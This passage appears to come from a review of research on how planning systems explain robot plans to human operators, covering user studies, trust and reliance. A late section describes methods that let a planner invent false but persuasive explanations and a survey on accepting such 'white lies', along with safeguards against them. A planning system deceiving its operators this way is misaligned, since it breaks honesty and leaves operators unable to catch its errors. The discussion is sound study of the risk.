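3. It works out which actions make later actions possible and which ones achieve a goal.
4. It writes a sentence for each remaining action and adds the reasons with phrases such as "so" and "which will allow".

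The tags take less work than writing a full sentence template for every action. The program can also change the tense, so it can describe a plan before, during or after execution. It picks among the alternative verbs at random, which makes the text less repetitive but could confuse operators. An operator who reads "travel" in one line and "move" in the next may wonder whether these are different actions.

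Four settings control the length of the text: how much detail each sentence has, which part of the plan the text covers, whether the program merges actions, and how many reasons it gives. Canal and colleagues counted the words in descriptions of plans from several domains. They found that merging actions and leaving out details made the text shorter, and each additional level of reasons made it longer.

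They then surveyed 42 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about planning. Everyone read two descriptions of the same plan for two office robots, one a step-by-step account without reasons and the other a summary with reasons. Unlike in the earlier studies, participants had to answer multiple-choice questions about why certain actions were in the plan, so the survey measured understanding as well as opinion.

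| | Step by step, without reasons | Summary, with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who answered correctly | About half | Over 80% |
| Best result on any question | 62% | 98% |
| Participants who didn't know the answer | 20% to 40% | 2% at most |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Ease of answering, out of 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The summary did much better than the step-by-step account, but this may be because only the summary gave reasons, which the questions asked for. To separate the effect of summarizing from the effect of giving reasons, Canal and colleagues would also have needed to test a step-by-step account with reasons and a summary without them. Their program could have produced both, since it has separate settings for merging actions and for giving reasons.

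The reasons cover only what an action leads to. In the corridor example, the program could write that the robot will take the long corridor to reach the casualty. That is true, but the operator would still not know about the rubble. Some participants noticed this kind of gap and asked for the underlying reasons for the actions.

#### Comparing two plans in words

*Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that explains the difference between two plans. In its example, a person asks a robot for a drink, and the robot can bring tea or cola. The robot stores facts about both plans in an ontology, a formal vocabulary with rules for drawing conclusions. The tea plan has a cost of 27 and the cola plan has a cost of 59, so it follows from the rules that the tea plan has the lower cost and, in this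 case, is better.

The program then removes the facts that are the same for both plans and turns the rest into sentences. It has three levels of detail. The first gives only an overall comparison of the plans. The second adds each plan's steps and properties, and the third adds facts about those, such as the exact costs and the order of the steps.

The researchers tested the program on 30 pairs of plans, some with more than 50 actions, and compared it with an older program that describes each plan separately. They estimated listening time at 160 words per minute. They measured reading difficulty with the Dale-Chall formula, which scores a text by the length of its sentences and the share of its words missing from a list of 3,000 common ones. Lower scores mean easier text, and a score of about 9 suits an average college student.

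| Level of detail | Listening time, plans described separately | Listening time, plans compared | Difficulty, plans described separately | Difficulty, plans compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 seconds | 9 seconds | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 171 seconds | 101 seconds | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 783 seconds | 259 seconds | 2.8 | 7.9 |

The text with the easiest readability score in the table takes 13 minutes to listen to. It scores as easy because it consists of many short sentences. A readability formula can detect sentences that are hard to read, but not whether a text is too long to be useful.

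At the two higher levels, comparing the plans directly makes the text much shorter, but even 101 seconds is a long time for an operator in the middle of a rescue. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues suggest starting with the first level and adding more only if the person asks. In the drinks example, though, the first level gives little more than the claim that the tea plan is better and has a lower cost, with no reason why. They also propose limiting the text to certain topics. Covering only costs and similar properties reduces the number of facts in the example from 15 to 7. They have not yet tested any of these texts on users, so the figures don't show what people get out of them.

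### Do pictures help?

Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021), in *VizXP*, tested whether diagrams help people better understand corrections to their beliefs about a task. Participants had to plan the delivery of a package by truck and plane. Because the researchers couldn't directly observe what participants believed, they gave them a false belief at the start. They told some that planes can land anywhere, when planes can land only at hubs, and gave others the wrong starting location for the package.

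Participants first made a plan based on this false information. Those who succeeded then received a correction, either as text alone or as the same text in a display that also showed the map and the steps of their plan, with the mistakes highlighted. Participants then answered seven questions and tried to fix their plan. The analysis included 169 of the 200 people recruited.

| | Text and pictures | Text only | Significant? |
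|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 | Yes |
| Participants who fixed their plan | 69.8% | 62.7% | No |
| Average time to fix the plan | 203 seconds | 251 seconds | No |

The pictures helped people answer, on average, about two-thirds of a question more. This result is slightly uncertain because the statistical test lists 193 participants instead of 169, with no explanation. The other two results point in the same direction but could easily be due to chance.

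Eleven participants answered at least six of the seven questions correctly but failed to fix their plan. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to slips and conclude that the questions are the better measure of understanding. Some people may instead be able to repeat a correction without being able to use it. Fixing the plan is the more important test for an operator, and the study found no clear benefit from pictures on that test.

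#### A different experiment with a similar design

This study and the user study in the 2022 paper by Vasileiou and colleagues are separate experiments on different questions. They are easy to confuse because several of the same researchers worked on both, and both used the same recruitment website, a similar display and a package delivery.

In the 2022 study, a truck has to carry a package between cities without running out of fuel. Participants were taught that the truck burns one gallon per mile, but it really burns two, so the direct route they planned would leave it stranded. One group then received an explanation in text and pictures, while the control group found out only which of their actions were wrong. The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed the results of 72, excluding those who failed the first task or made a plan that needed no correction.

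With the explanation, 32 of 35 participants (91%) fixed their plan, compared with 9 of 37 (24%) without it. The group with the explanation also averaged six correct answers out of eight. The effect is much larger than in the 2021 study, which makes sense because telling someone the real fuel consumption should matter more than adding a diagram to a text.

The result supports the basic idea of model reconciliation, that correcting a false belief helps people plan. It doesn't show whether pictures are better than text, because the group with the explanation got both. It also doesn't test the program's wording, since the researchers wrote the text by hand. Only one false number needed correcting, so there was no long explanation to compare with a short one.

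### Letting a language model do the talking

Templates and tags produce stiff sentences and cover only the questions their designers expected. A large language model can accept a question in the operator's own words and put the answer into ordinary English, while a planner still works out the answer. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (March 2026) describes such a system for questions about goal conflicts.

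The running example is a parent with a free afternoon. The parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the system goes through three steps:

1. A language model identifies the type of question, in this case "how can I achieve this goal?", and matches "cook" to the goal of making dinner.
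2. An ordinary program computes the answer, which is that the parent has to drop the match.
3. A language model writes the reply, for example that the parent would need to cancel the match.

Another copy of the model writes up to three suggested questions at each stage. All the copies are GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model now well behind the best ones.

#### What did users do with it?

The researchers recruited 131 people for a harder version of the afternoon planning task, with 19 goals and 224 conflicts among them. Each goal was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the best combination. One group used the language model, while the other chose questions from a fixed list and got answers from templates.

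| | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 65 |
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants with the highest possible score | 10 | 9 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The language model made no significant difference to the scores, but participants rated its explanations as significantly more helpful. Here too, people's opinions of an explanation did not match how well they performed with it.

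The group with the language model asked half as many questions, but each question covered more. Participants often asked whether they could add any other goal to their plan, and the system then checked every remaining goal. They asked 11.4 questions on average, which led to about 42 separate queries. About 62% of the questions came from the system's suggestions. Half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer, without a follow-up.

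People who asked the language model more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.33, but there was no such pattern with the templates. The conversations may have helped, or more motivated participants may have both asked more and planned better, although it is then unclear why the template group didn't show the same pattern.

#### Did the model say what the planner found?

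A language model can distort an answer when it interprets the question or when it words the reply. The researchers checked the interpretation step by reading 100 randomly chosen questions, and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly. In most of the other cases, it either asked for clarification it didn't need or treated a new question as a follow-up. Treating a new question as a follow-up is more serious, because the system then writes a reply without querying the planner. The researchers say these errors usually led the user to ask again. A stronger model would probably make fewer of them.

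They did not check the wording of the replies because they considered it too hard to measure whether a summary is correct. The missing check matters most when there are many conflicts, because a template can list them all but the language model has to choose which ones to mention. If it leaves out an important one, the reply will still sound complete. Omissions like this were one reason Terra and colleagues kept templates for their answers.

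At least part of the check should be possible for goal conflicts. The planner's answer is a list of goals, so a second program could extract the goals from the reply and compare the two lists. If they didn't match, the system could fall back on a template. The comparison would catch a missing or invented goal, but not a reply that named the right goals and got the relationship between them wrong.

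## Do explanations help people understand and decide?

A short, clearly worded explanation that is faithful to the planner can still be useless to its reader. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to measure what people do with it. The five main ways of doing this each have a weakness.

| Measure | In the corridor example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the plan | Why can't the robot take the short corridor? | People may repeat an explanation without being able to use it |
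| Predictions | Which way will the robot go if someone removes the rubble? | A lucky guess looks the same as understanding |
| Decisions | Should the operator approve the detour? | People may not want what the researchers assume they want |
| Time | How long does the operator take to decide? | A quick decision may be wrong |
| Ratings | Was the explanation satisfying? | People can like an explanation that misleads them |

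A study also needs something to compare the explanation with, because if everyone gets an explanation and does well, they might have done just as well without one.

### Can people tell whether a plan is the best one?

After model reconciliation, the plan should look optimal to the operator. Chakraborti and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a game in which 27 people played the commander of a search-and-rescue robot. Each person saw 12 maps that might be out of date, each showing the robot's planned route, and judged whether the route was the best one or merely worked. If they were unsure, they could ask for an explanation, which came as corrections to their map.

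Participants gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They lost 5 points for an explanation and none for skipping a map. An explanation therefore improved their expected score only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than about 7 percentage points (5/70). The researchers also warned participants that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, although none of the routes were impossible.

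In the game, people who asked for an explanation got one of three kinds at random: every difference between the maps, a minimally complete explanation, or a partial one that showed that the route worked but not always that it was the best. They usually answered correctly with all three kinds.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there was no group without explanations and "optimal" was usually the right answer. It was always right after a full or minimally complete explanation, and right on seven of the 12 maps after a partial one. If the three kinds of explanation came up equally often, a player who ignored them and always answered "optimal" would have scored 86%. The other five maps are a better test, because a partial explanation of those left open the possibility of a better route. Players usually answered correctly in these cases too, but 27 players would have produced only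 about 45 of them even if everyone had asked for an explanation every time.

#### When people ask

In theory, an operator needs an explanation when the plan looks worse than some other plan on their own map. About 40% of the time, players in this position did not ask for one. When the route was already the best one on their map, they still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of working out the best route in one's head and to the caution that the game encouraged. A player who asked for explanations on all 12 maps and got every map right would still have 540 points, exactly enough for the top bonus.

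These rates are only approximate. An earlier version of the paper, which Chakraborti and colleagues released in 2018, lists 382 cases with the robot's best route, 25 with a compromise and 40 with the route the player would expect. These add up to 447 cases, but 27 people with 12 maps each could have seen only 324.

The 2018 version also reports how much worse the robot's routes became when it avoided explanations. Its best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. The compromise routes had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while the expected routes needed none but had a cost of 16, almost three times that of the best routes. People still asked about a third of the expected routes. They asked about the compromise routes roughly as often as the best ones, because both looked wrong on their maps. A compromise therefore shortens the explanation but does not make the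 operator less likely to ask for one.

Some players asked much more readily than others, and the players seemed to fall into two groups. A planner could account for this by learning how each operator weighs a longer explanation against a less efficient plan.

#### When people do the explaining

In a companion study, 22 people played the robot's role and marked corrections on a teammate's map to justify 12 routes. The 12 people who could mark as much as they liked mostly showed every difference between the maps. The researchers asked the other ten to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People can evidently produce such explanations, but they don't seem to prefer them when the maps have few differences and there is no time pressure.

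The researchers had shown everyone how to explain a route by correcting a map, so the study can't show that people would do this naturally. It does suggest that corrections are not always enough. Participants were more confident that corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written notes. Some compared the route's cost with that of alternatives. Others left out corrections that a teammate could work out by watching. For example, a teammate who has just seen the robot drive through a passage knows that the passage is open.

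### Answering questions about a team of robots

Boggess and colleagues ran two studies of their explanations for teams of robots without central control. In each study, every participant used both the new explanations and a baseline, in an order that varied from person to person. This design keeps differences in ability between participants from distorting the comparison.

In the study of team summaries, twenty people used both the new summaries and a baseline. The new summaries listed the three most frequent plans, with a table of who does what and a list of rules about the order of tasks. The baseline was a set of flowcharts, one for each robot, with that robot's most likely sequence of tasks highlighted. With each method, participants answered six questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another.

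People answered 4.25 of the six questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts, and took about as long with either. The improvement is statistically significant, but the flowcharts were a weak baseline for questions about teamwork. For example, if robots 1 and 2 rescue a casualty together in 40% of runs, robots 1 and 3 in 35%, and robots 2 and 3 in 25%, then each robot takes part in more than half of the rescues. All three flowcharts could therefore highlight the rescue, even though only two robots carry it out in any one run.

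The other study tested answers to operators' questions with 21 participants, using a search-and-rescue mission with four robots and four tasks. For "why not" questions, for instance, participants saw a map on which the robots had failed to do a task, read the explanation and then predicted what would happen on another map. Participants did better with the new explanations on "when", "why not" and "what" questions. For each type of question, the average improvement was more than twice the standard deviation of the individual improvements, which is a very large effect.

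The new explanations included "may" conditions, such as a fire that may need to be put out first. These made the explanations more complex, yet people took no longer to answer and rated the explanations higher on all seven qualities in the questionnaire. People apparently accept a little uncertainty if it helps them predict what will happen. But the list of possible conditions was short because there were only four tasks, and nobody tested the warehouse answer, which has 153 "may" conditions.

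As in the study of summaries, the baseline was at a disadvantage. It pooled the results of a method for single robots, so it could leave out a condition that depended on a teammate or include an irrelevant one. Someone who fully understood an answer with either error could still make the wrong prediction. So the study is good evidence that people can use correct information about a team, but not that the new wording is easier to follow.

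### Finding a better plan

*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations of goal conflicts lead to better plans. Participants had a list of goals, each worth a fixed number of points, and could not achieve them all. They picked some goals, the planner produced a plan for them, and they tried again with a different selection. Half the participants could also ask why a plan left out a certain goal, and the system told them what they would have to give up for it.

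The researchers ran the study online with three tasks and 100 participants for each, 50 with explanations and 50 without. Participants had up to 30 minutes and received £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50 that depended on their best plan. The table gives the *p*-value for the difference in average score at three moments. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and a result is usually called significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05.

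| Task | Goals | Conflicts | *p* after 9 minutes | *p* after 18 minutes | *p* after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering packages with limited fuel | 15 | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Planning a parent's afternoon | 13 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Operating a Mars rover | 14 | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The group with explanations had the higher average throughout all three tasks. In the delivery task, the two groups started level, but the group without explanations stopped improving sooner. In the rover task, the group with explanations improved faster at first, but the others caught up. Experience with the system also seemed to matter more in the rover task. Among people with explanations, those who had already done another task scored higher than newcomers. Among returning participants alone, the advantage of having explanations was larger but still not significant.

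This is the best evidence so far that explanations of plans can improve decisions, because both groups had the same planner and could request as many plans as they liked in the time available. But three features of the study make the size of the benefit uncertain.

- **Who stayed in the study.** The researchers removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question. There was no matching rule for the other group, beyond a general check that people had taken the task seriously. People who ask questions may be more motivated, so some of the difference may have come from the selection.
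- **Repeat participants.** About three-quarters of the participants did at least two of the tasks, and they stayed in the same group each time. If one group happened to include more good planners, it would have had an advantage in several tasks.
- **Hints.** When the planner could add the goal in question without dropping any of the goals the person had selected, the system said so. A participant could follow that advice and score more points without understanding any of the conflicts.

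The fixed points are also artificial. With known values for every goal, a suitable planner could have found the best plan by itself. The researchers needed the points because paid volunteers don't care whether an imaginary rover takes a photograph. A real operator does care, but may not know how much a goal matters until they see what they would have to give up for it.

The earlier paper *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2021) describes a smaller run with 40 people for each task. NASA staff would have been the ideal participants for the rover task, but administrative obstacles ruled them out. The researchers tried to avoid conflicts between just two goals, since people spot and remember those easily. The rover task had more of these conflicts than the other two tasks, which may be one reason explanations helped less there.

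In the 2022 study, the researchers asked participants who had received no explanations what they would have liked to know. About 16% of the answers described something like goal conflicts. Another 14% were about the rules of the task, such as whether one truck could pick up a package that another had left. A list of conflicts doesn't answer questions about the rules, but correcting the person's understanding of the task would.

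### Does knowing more lead to better choices?

#### Hazards or instructions

An operator can follow good directions without knowing the reasons for them. In the second user study of SPEAR, the method that picks the adequate warning that needs the least communication, Tabrez and colleagues compared descriptions of good and bad places with step-by-step instructions. They recruited 38 people online for the same five tasks as their earlier study of wording, including crossing a grid and rescuing people from a fire. Each participant chose an action, read a message from the robot and chose again.

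Half of the participants read a message about places, for example that there were bad rewards in the purple and orange cells. The other half read instructions such as "Move one cell to your right." GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, wrote these from descriptions by participants in the earlier study, and experts checked them.

| Average | Places described | Steps listed | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
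| Tasks with accurate knowledge, out of 5 | 4.11 | 1.82 | under 0.0001 |
| Tasks with the correct choice, out of 5 | 4.31 | 4.74 | 0.157 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 5.83 | 4.66 | 0.009 |
| Mental load, out of 7 | 3.56 | 2.73 | 0.076 |

People who read about the hazards knew far more about the task than people who read the instructions. The study's design explains part of this difference, because the instructions didn't mention the hazards and people could only infer them. The extra knowledge could help if circumstances change. For example, if a door on the route is locked, someone who knows where the fire is can look for another safe route, while someone with only a list of steps may be stuck. The study didn't test a situation like this.

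Tabrez and colleagues predicted that the two groups would choose equally well, and they treated the lack of a significant difference as support for this. But a *p*-value of 0.157 means only that chance could easily have produced the difference, not that there is no real difference. The averages correspond to 13 wrong choices out of 95 in the group that read about hazards and 5 out of 95 in the group with instructions. If a larger study found the same rates, describing the hazards would lead to more than twice as many mistakes as giving instructions.

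Researchers who want to show that two kinds of message work equally well need to decide in advance how big a difference they could accept, then collect enough data to show that the true difference is very likely smaller. With 19 people in each group, the range of plausible differences is wide. The scores were also close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference to appear.

People also found the instructions somewhat less mentally demanding, but the study was too small to tell whether this was chance. Tabrez and colleagues conclude from their research as a whole that SPEAR's explanations reduce mental load. The rankings in the earlier study support this, but the averages in this study point the other way.

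Participants' comments suggest why someone might accept the extra effort. Some people who were given instructions complained that these didn't explain why the decision was the best one. One person in the other group wrote that the information led to "more calculated decisions".

#### When an explanation changes the goal

Caglar and colleagues found that additional information can make choices worse, at least by their own measure. They recruited 120 people online and asked them to choose routes for robots in six scenarios. The robot always recommended a route that passed advertisements. Each scenario also had a route without advertisements, and three had a route that the robot could not complete.

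A third of the participants got no explanation, and another third got an explanation of the robot's recommendation. The rest also learned that the designer had arranged the scene, or the robot itself, so that the robot would pass the advertisements. After choosing, participants watched a short video of the trip. Their pay was fixed, so a route without advertisements saved them unpaid time.

People who received only an explanation of the recommendation chose the working route without advertisements 55.8% of the time when there were two routes and 35% when there were three. People who also knew the designer's aim chose it only 18.3% and 9.2% of the time, but they trusted the designer more (0.77 compared with 0.71, on a scale up to 1).

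It is doubtful whether these people made worse decisions. Each advertisement added only about three seconds, so they had little reason to avoid it. Several participants also seemed to think they were supposed to help the designer, and one worried that avoiding the advertisements might mean "failing the brief". They had understood the explanation but took the designer's aim as an instruction. Caglar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and think the delay was too short to put the participants' interests in conflict with the designer's.

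The impossible routes are a fairer test because nobody wanted the robot to get stuck. People chose one 45.8% of the time without an explanation, 24.2% with an explanation of the recommendation, and 30.9% when the explanation also included the designer's aim. So explanations prevented many failures, but people still chose an impossible route about a quarter of the time, even after reading, for instance, that the robot was too wide for narrow gaps.

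### Do ratings match performance?

Some studies rely only on ratings. In 2021, Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to imagine working in a warehouse with the robots Tom and Jerry and to explore the robots' plan. All could ask "why not?" questions and see a new plan for each suggestion. For ten volunteers, the system highlighted the costs and the differences between the two plans. The other ten saw the same plans side by side without highlighting.

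| | With highlighting | Without highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Median satisfaction, out of 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Average number of questions | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Average time | 24.2 minutes | 21.1 minutes |

Highlighting evidently made the system more pleasant to use, but the study did not test whether it helped people understand the plan. The additional questions could mean that people were more engaged or that they had more left to ask. The study also did not measure the effect of replanning, because both groups had it.

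The reported *p*-value, about 0.0000001, also looks too small for 20 people. It is consistent with counting every answer to every rating question as a separate observation, which overstates the certainty because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The participants' comments may be more informative than the test. Participants liked comparing plans, but some still wanted the rules behind the plan or the reason for a particular action, and one wanted the explanation as a sentence.

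The next table sets the ratings beside the performance results from the other studies.

| Study | People | Compared with | Performance | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 27 | Nothing | Mostly correct | Mostly positive |
| Eifler and colleagues | 100 for each task | No explanations | Better in two of three tasks | Helpfulness about 6 out of 7 in all three |
| Boggess and colleagues, summaries | 20 | One flowchart per robot | Better | Higher on one of seven qualities |
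| Boggess and colleagues, answers | 21 | Pooled single-robot answers | Better on all three question types | Higher on all seven qualities |
| Tabrez and colleagues | 38 | Step-by-step instructions | More knowledge, no significant difference in choices | More trust |
| Caglar and colleagues, designer's aim | 80 of the 120 | The robot's explanation alone | Fewer routes without advertisements | More trust in the designer, no difference in satisfaction |

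People's scores and their ratings of the explanations often disagree, in both directions. People with team summaries answered about one more question in six correctly, but they rated the summaries higher only for completeness, even though they knew their scores when they filled in the questionnaire. Boggess and colleagues suspect that people liked the flowcharts because they were familiar. In the rover task, by contrast, people found the explanations as helpful as in the other two tasks, but their final scores were hardly better than those of people who had no explanations.

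Satisfaction ratings can reveal problems that a test misses, such as an explanation that people find too tiring to use every day. But ratings alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer the team summaries, and they showed no difference when the designer's aim changed people's choices.

### What were the explanations competing against?

A baseline's strength can depend on the measure. Step-by-step instructions are hard to beat at getting someone to make the right move, but they are a weak baseline when the test is about hazards they don't mention. The flowcharts and pooled answers in the team studies were weak baselines for both questions and predictions.

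The team studies come closest to directly comparing two explanation methods, since one baseline used Hayes and Shah's 2017 method. Chakraborti and colleagues also gave people different kinds of explanation, but the right answer depended on which kind a person received, so the scores can't show which kind is clearer.

None of these studies compared the best versions of any two main approaches on the same task. An operator who asks "why not photograph the stairwell?" could reasonably be given a second plan, a list of goals to give up or a correction to their understanding of the task, but the studies didn't test which of these leads to the best decision. The participants were mostly students and online volunteers rather than people who supervise robots for a living, and none had to decide within seconds during a real emergency.

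## Do explanations make operators trust a planner that is wrong?

Operators need to accept good plans and reject bad ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice. In the corridor example, overruling the detour and sending the robot into the rubble is disuse. If a crew has already removed the rubble but the planner's map still shows it, approving the detour is misuse.

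Trust ratings don't show whether people's reliance on a planner is justified, because high trust is appropriate when the planner is nearly always right but dangerous when it is often wrong. The studies of SPEAR and of the designer's aim measured trust only with ratings. Overall accuracy can also mislead. Someone who accepts everything from a planner that is right 80% of the time will be right 80% of the time without catching a single error. A useful study therefore has to include bad advice and measure separately how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice.

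### Catching bad advice in a kitchen

Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, ran a study with a cooking game. Players had to deliver several meals on time while an assistant suggested the next action. In some groups, the researchers replaced about 15% of the suggestions with an action for a later meal. These suggestions were hard to spot because they were sensible kitchen actions at the wrong time. Players knew that the assistant could be wrong and that they should look out for bad suggestions.

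The suggestions came in three forms:

| Form | Example | What the player can check |
|---|---|---|
| Action only | Chop the tomato | Whether the action is possible |
| Causal chain | Chop the tomato for the salad, pasta or veggie burger | Whether any meal needs the action |
| Subgoal | Chop the tomato for the salad | Whether the salad should come next |

The researchers recruited 120 people online and kept the 105 who made an effort to play, 15 in each of seven groups. Six groups got suggestions in one of the three forms from an assistant that was either always right or right about 85% of the time. The seventh got no suggestions. After a tutorial and a practice game, everyone played two games with their assistant and a final game without it.

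With the unreliable assistant, people followed the good suggestions at similarly high rates whichever form they saw. Those who saw the subgoal avoided more of the bad suggestions, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two games, and with 15 people per group the evidence is modest. The subgoal probably helped because a stated purpose is easy to check. If the salad is due first, people who read that the tomato is for the burger can see the mistake. They can't see it from the causal chain, which lists every meal that could use the tomato.

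The subgoals also seemed to teach people the game. In the final game, people who had seen subgoals delivered their meals with less delay than people who had received only actions from the unreliable assistant. This was true even if their own assistant had been unreliable. An operator whose planner goes offline during a mission could benefit in the same way.

However, the planner's original plan in this study was correct, and the researchers introduced errors into it afterwards. If a planner had wrong information about the kitchen itself, such as which meal is due first, the purpose it gave would fit that mistake.

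### More detail, faster agreement

Explanations gave less protection against bad advice in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023). The 193 participants, who were students and members of the public, chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. A decision aid recommended a vehicle based on travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. It gave accurate information and the right advice in 65% of missions for some groups and 90% for others. The aid compared only two options, so it was simpler than most planners.

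Half of the participants saw only the aid's final scores for each vehicle. The other half also saw which hazards the aid had counted and how much each had changed the score. This second group could catch an error by noticing, for instance, that a thunderstorm on the map was missing from the calculation.

| | Final scores only | Scores and calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted good advice and judged the information correctly | 88% | 94% |
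| Rejected bad advice from the 90% reliable aid | 67% | 65% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload, out of 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |

Seeing the calculation helped people use good advice, especially from the less reliable aid, but it didn't help them reject bad advice. People who saw the calculation rejected 76% of the bad advice from the less reliable aid and 65% from the more reliable one. The evidence of the error was on the screen, so those who accepted bad advice must have overlooked or misunderstood that evidence. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people check less when an aid is usually right, but they didn't track where people looked, so they can't be sure. The trust ratings didn't reveal the problem, because they depended on the aid's reliability and not on the amount of detail.

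Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments with this kind of task. On average, more detail led to faster correct decisions, a lower workload, more trust and more acceptance of good advice. It also made people more inclined to agree with the aid in general, and it didn't make them better at rejecting bad advice. Tatasciore and colleagues add that, in earlier research, detail did not make up for the accuracy lost under high time pressure.

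Researchers have tried several remedies. In two of the six experiments, people could choose for each mission whether to see the calculation. They asked for it 41% of the time, mostly when a mission looked difficult, but this didn't make them more accurate. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the aid also displayed its confidence in its advice, which didn't improve accuracy either. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues removed the recommendation in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. People then seemed to study the information more closely, but the extra information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it.

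### When the planner's model is wrong

Most explanation methods for planners compute their answers from the planner's own model, so any error in the model carries over into the explanation. Suppose a crew cleared the rubble an hour ago and nobody updated the planner. The operator's map, which never showed the rubble, is now correct. Model reconciliation would find the difference between the two models and change the operator's to match the planner's. The detour would then be optimal in both models, so the operator would wrongly believe it was the best route.

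The other methods have the same weakness. If the operator asks for the short corridor, replanning still produces a 7-move plan, although the real robot could drive through it in 3 moves. A SAT solver could prove that no plan takes fewer than 5 moves, but the proof would apply only to the building as it was an hour ago.

In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues explicitly treat the planner's model as the ground truth, and an explanation changes only the operator's model. This assumption is still in use. In one of Sarwar's methods for hybrid systems, the operator suggests a route, and the program finds the first connection on it that is missing from the planner's model and deletes it from the operator's model. If that connection really exists, the operator loses a usable route.

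An explanation can still help the operator find the error if it makes a claim that someone can check. Someone with a camera can check "there is rubble in the short corridor", but not "the long corridor is optimal". The operator then needs a way to object, which RADAR, the system that RADAR-X extends, provides. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a fire commander who asks why a plan includes extra steps to alert the fire chief. In RADAR's model, someone has to alert the chief before sending out either rescuers or big engines. The commander accepts the rule for rescuers but rejects the one for engines, and RADAR updates its model and plans again.

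A veto works only if the operator notices the error. Methods that let both sides make corrections can also fail, when both sides are wrong. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a formal version for a person and a robot, neither of whom fully knows the situation. It looks for the explanations that minimise

*d*(what the person expects the robot to do, what the robot does) + *d*(what the robot expects the person to do, what the person does)

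where *d* measures the difference between two courses of action. The total is zero when each side predicts the other perfectly, which can also happen if they share the same false belief. The proposal therefore needs a separate check against the real situation, and its planned user study includes one.

### False but persuasive explanations

A small change to the search for corrections can make it produce lies as well. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues required every correction to agree with the planner's model and pointed out that a planner without this rule could deceive the operator. Their 2020 survey describes later work that drops the rule on purpose.

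To generate a lie, the program also looks for changes to the operator's model that make the plan seem optimal, but it may now choose changes that it has recorded as false. Sreedharan and colleagues note that this gives it many more possibilities to search, so telling the truth may take less computation. A designer could narrow the search by allowing only changes that remove something from the model.

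Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, give an example from a search-and-rescue team. A searcher takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks several passages, and an honest explanation has to mention all of them. Falsely telling a teammate that a single door on the left is blocked would be quicker and would also justify the route.

In the study, 147 online participants judged whether this white lie was acceptable. One group considered a person lying to another person, the second a robot lying to a person, and the third a person lying to a robot. Participants leaned towards accepting the lie, most clearly when the robot was deceived, with about 60% in favour. When the teammate was likely to find out, they still leaned towards accepting only the lie to a robot. A planner that gives an operator a false explanation reverses that case, because the machine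 deceives the person.

Participants were more positive about another short explanation, that the left and right parts of the building don't connect on the upper part of the map. This is true, although the searcher hadn't used it to choose the route. When one person gave this explanation to another, more than half of participants approved and only 15% objected. Support was even stronger when a robot gave it. An accurate summary may therefore remove much of the temptation to lie.

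The survey covered an imaginary mission, so nobody experienced the consequences of being misled. In a real one, a teammate who believes the door is blocked may take a casualty the long way round. Sreedharan and colleagues add that the robot's information could be wrong, and that people may judge a lie more harshly than an honest mistake.

The most direct safeguard is still the 2017 rule. A separate program could enforce it by checking each statement in an explanation against the planner's model. This would catch invented facts, but not errors in the model or a misleading choice of true facts. Testing explanations on people who know the job could catch some of these. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which covers a digital simulation of UK airspace, includes accurate explanation among the claims that developers must support for AI air traffic agents. It links this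 claim to European aviation safety guidance and to assessments by people.

### What the shortest explanation leaves out

A short explanation can be true and still hide the planner's mistake. Suppose the rubble is still there, but the robot has a new blade that clears it in 1 move instead of 4. Clearing the rubble and taking the short corridor now takes 4 moves, but the planner still chooses the 5-move detour because its model has the old clearing time.

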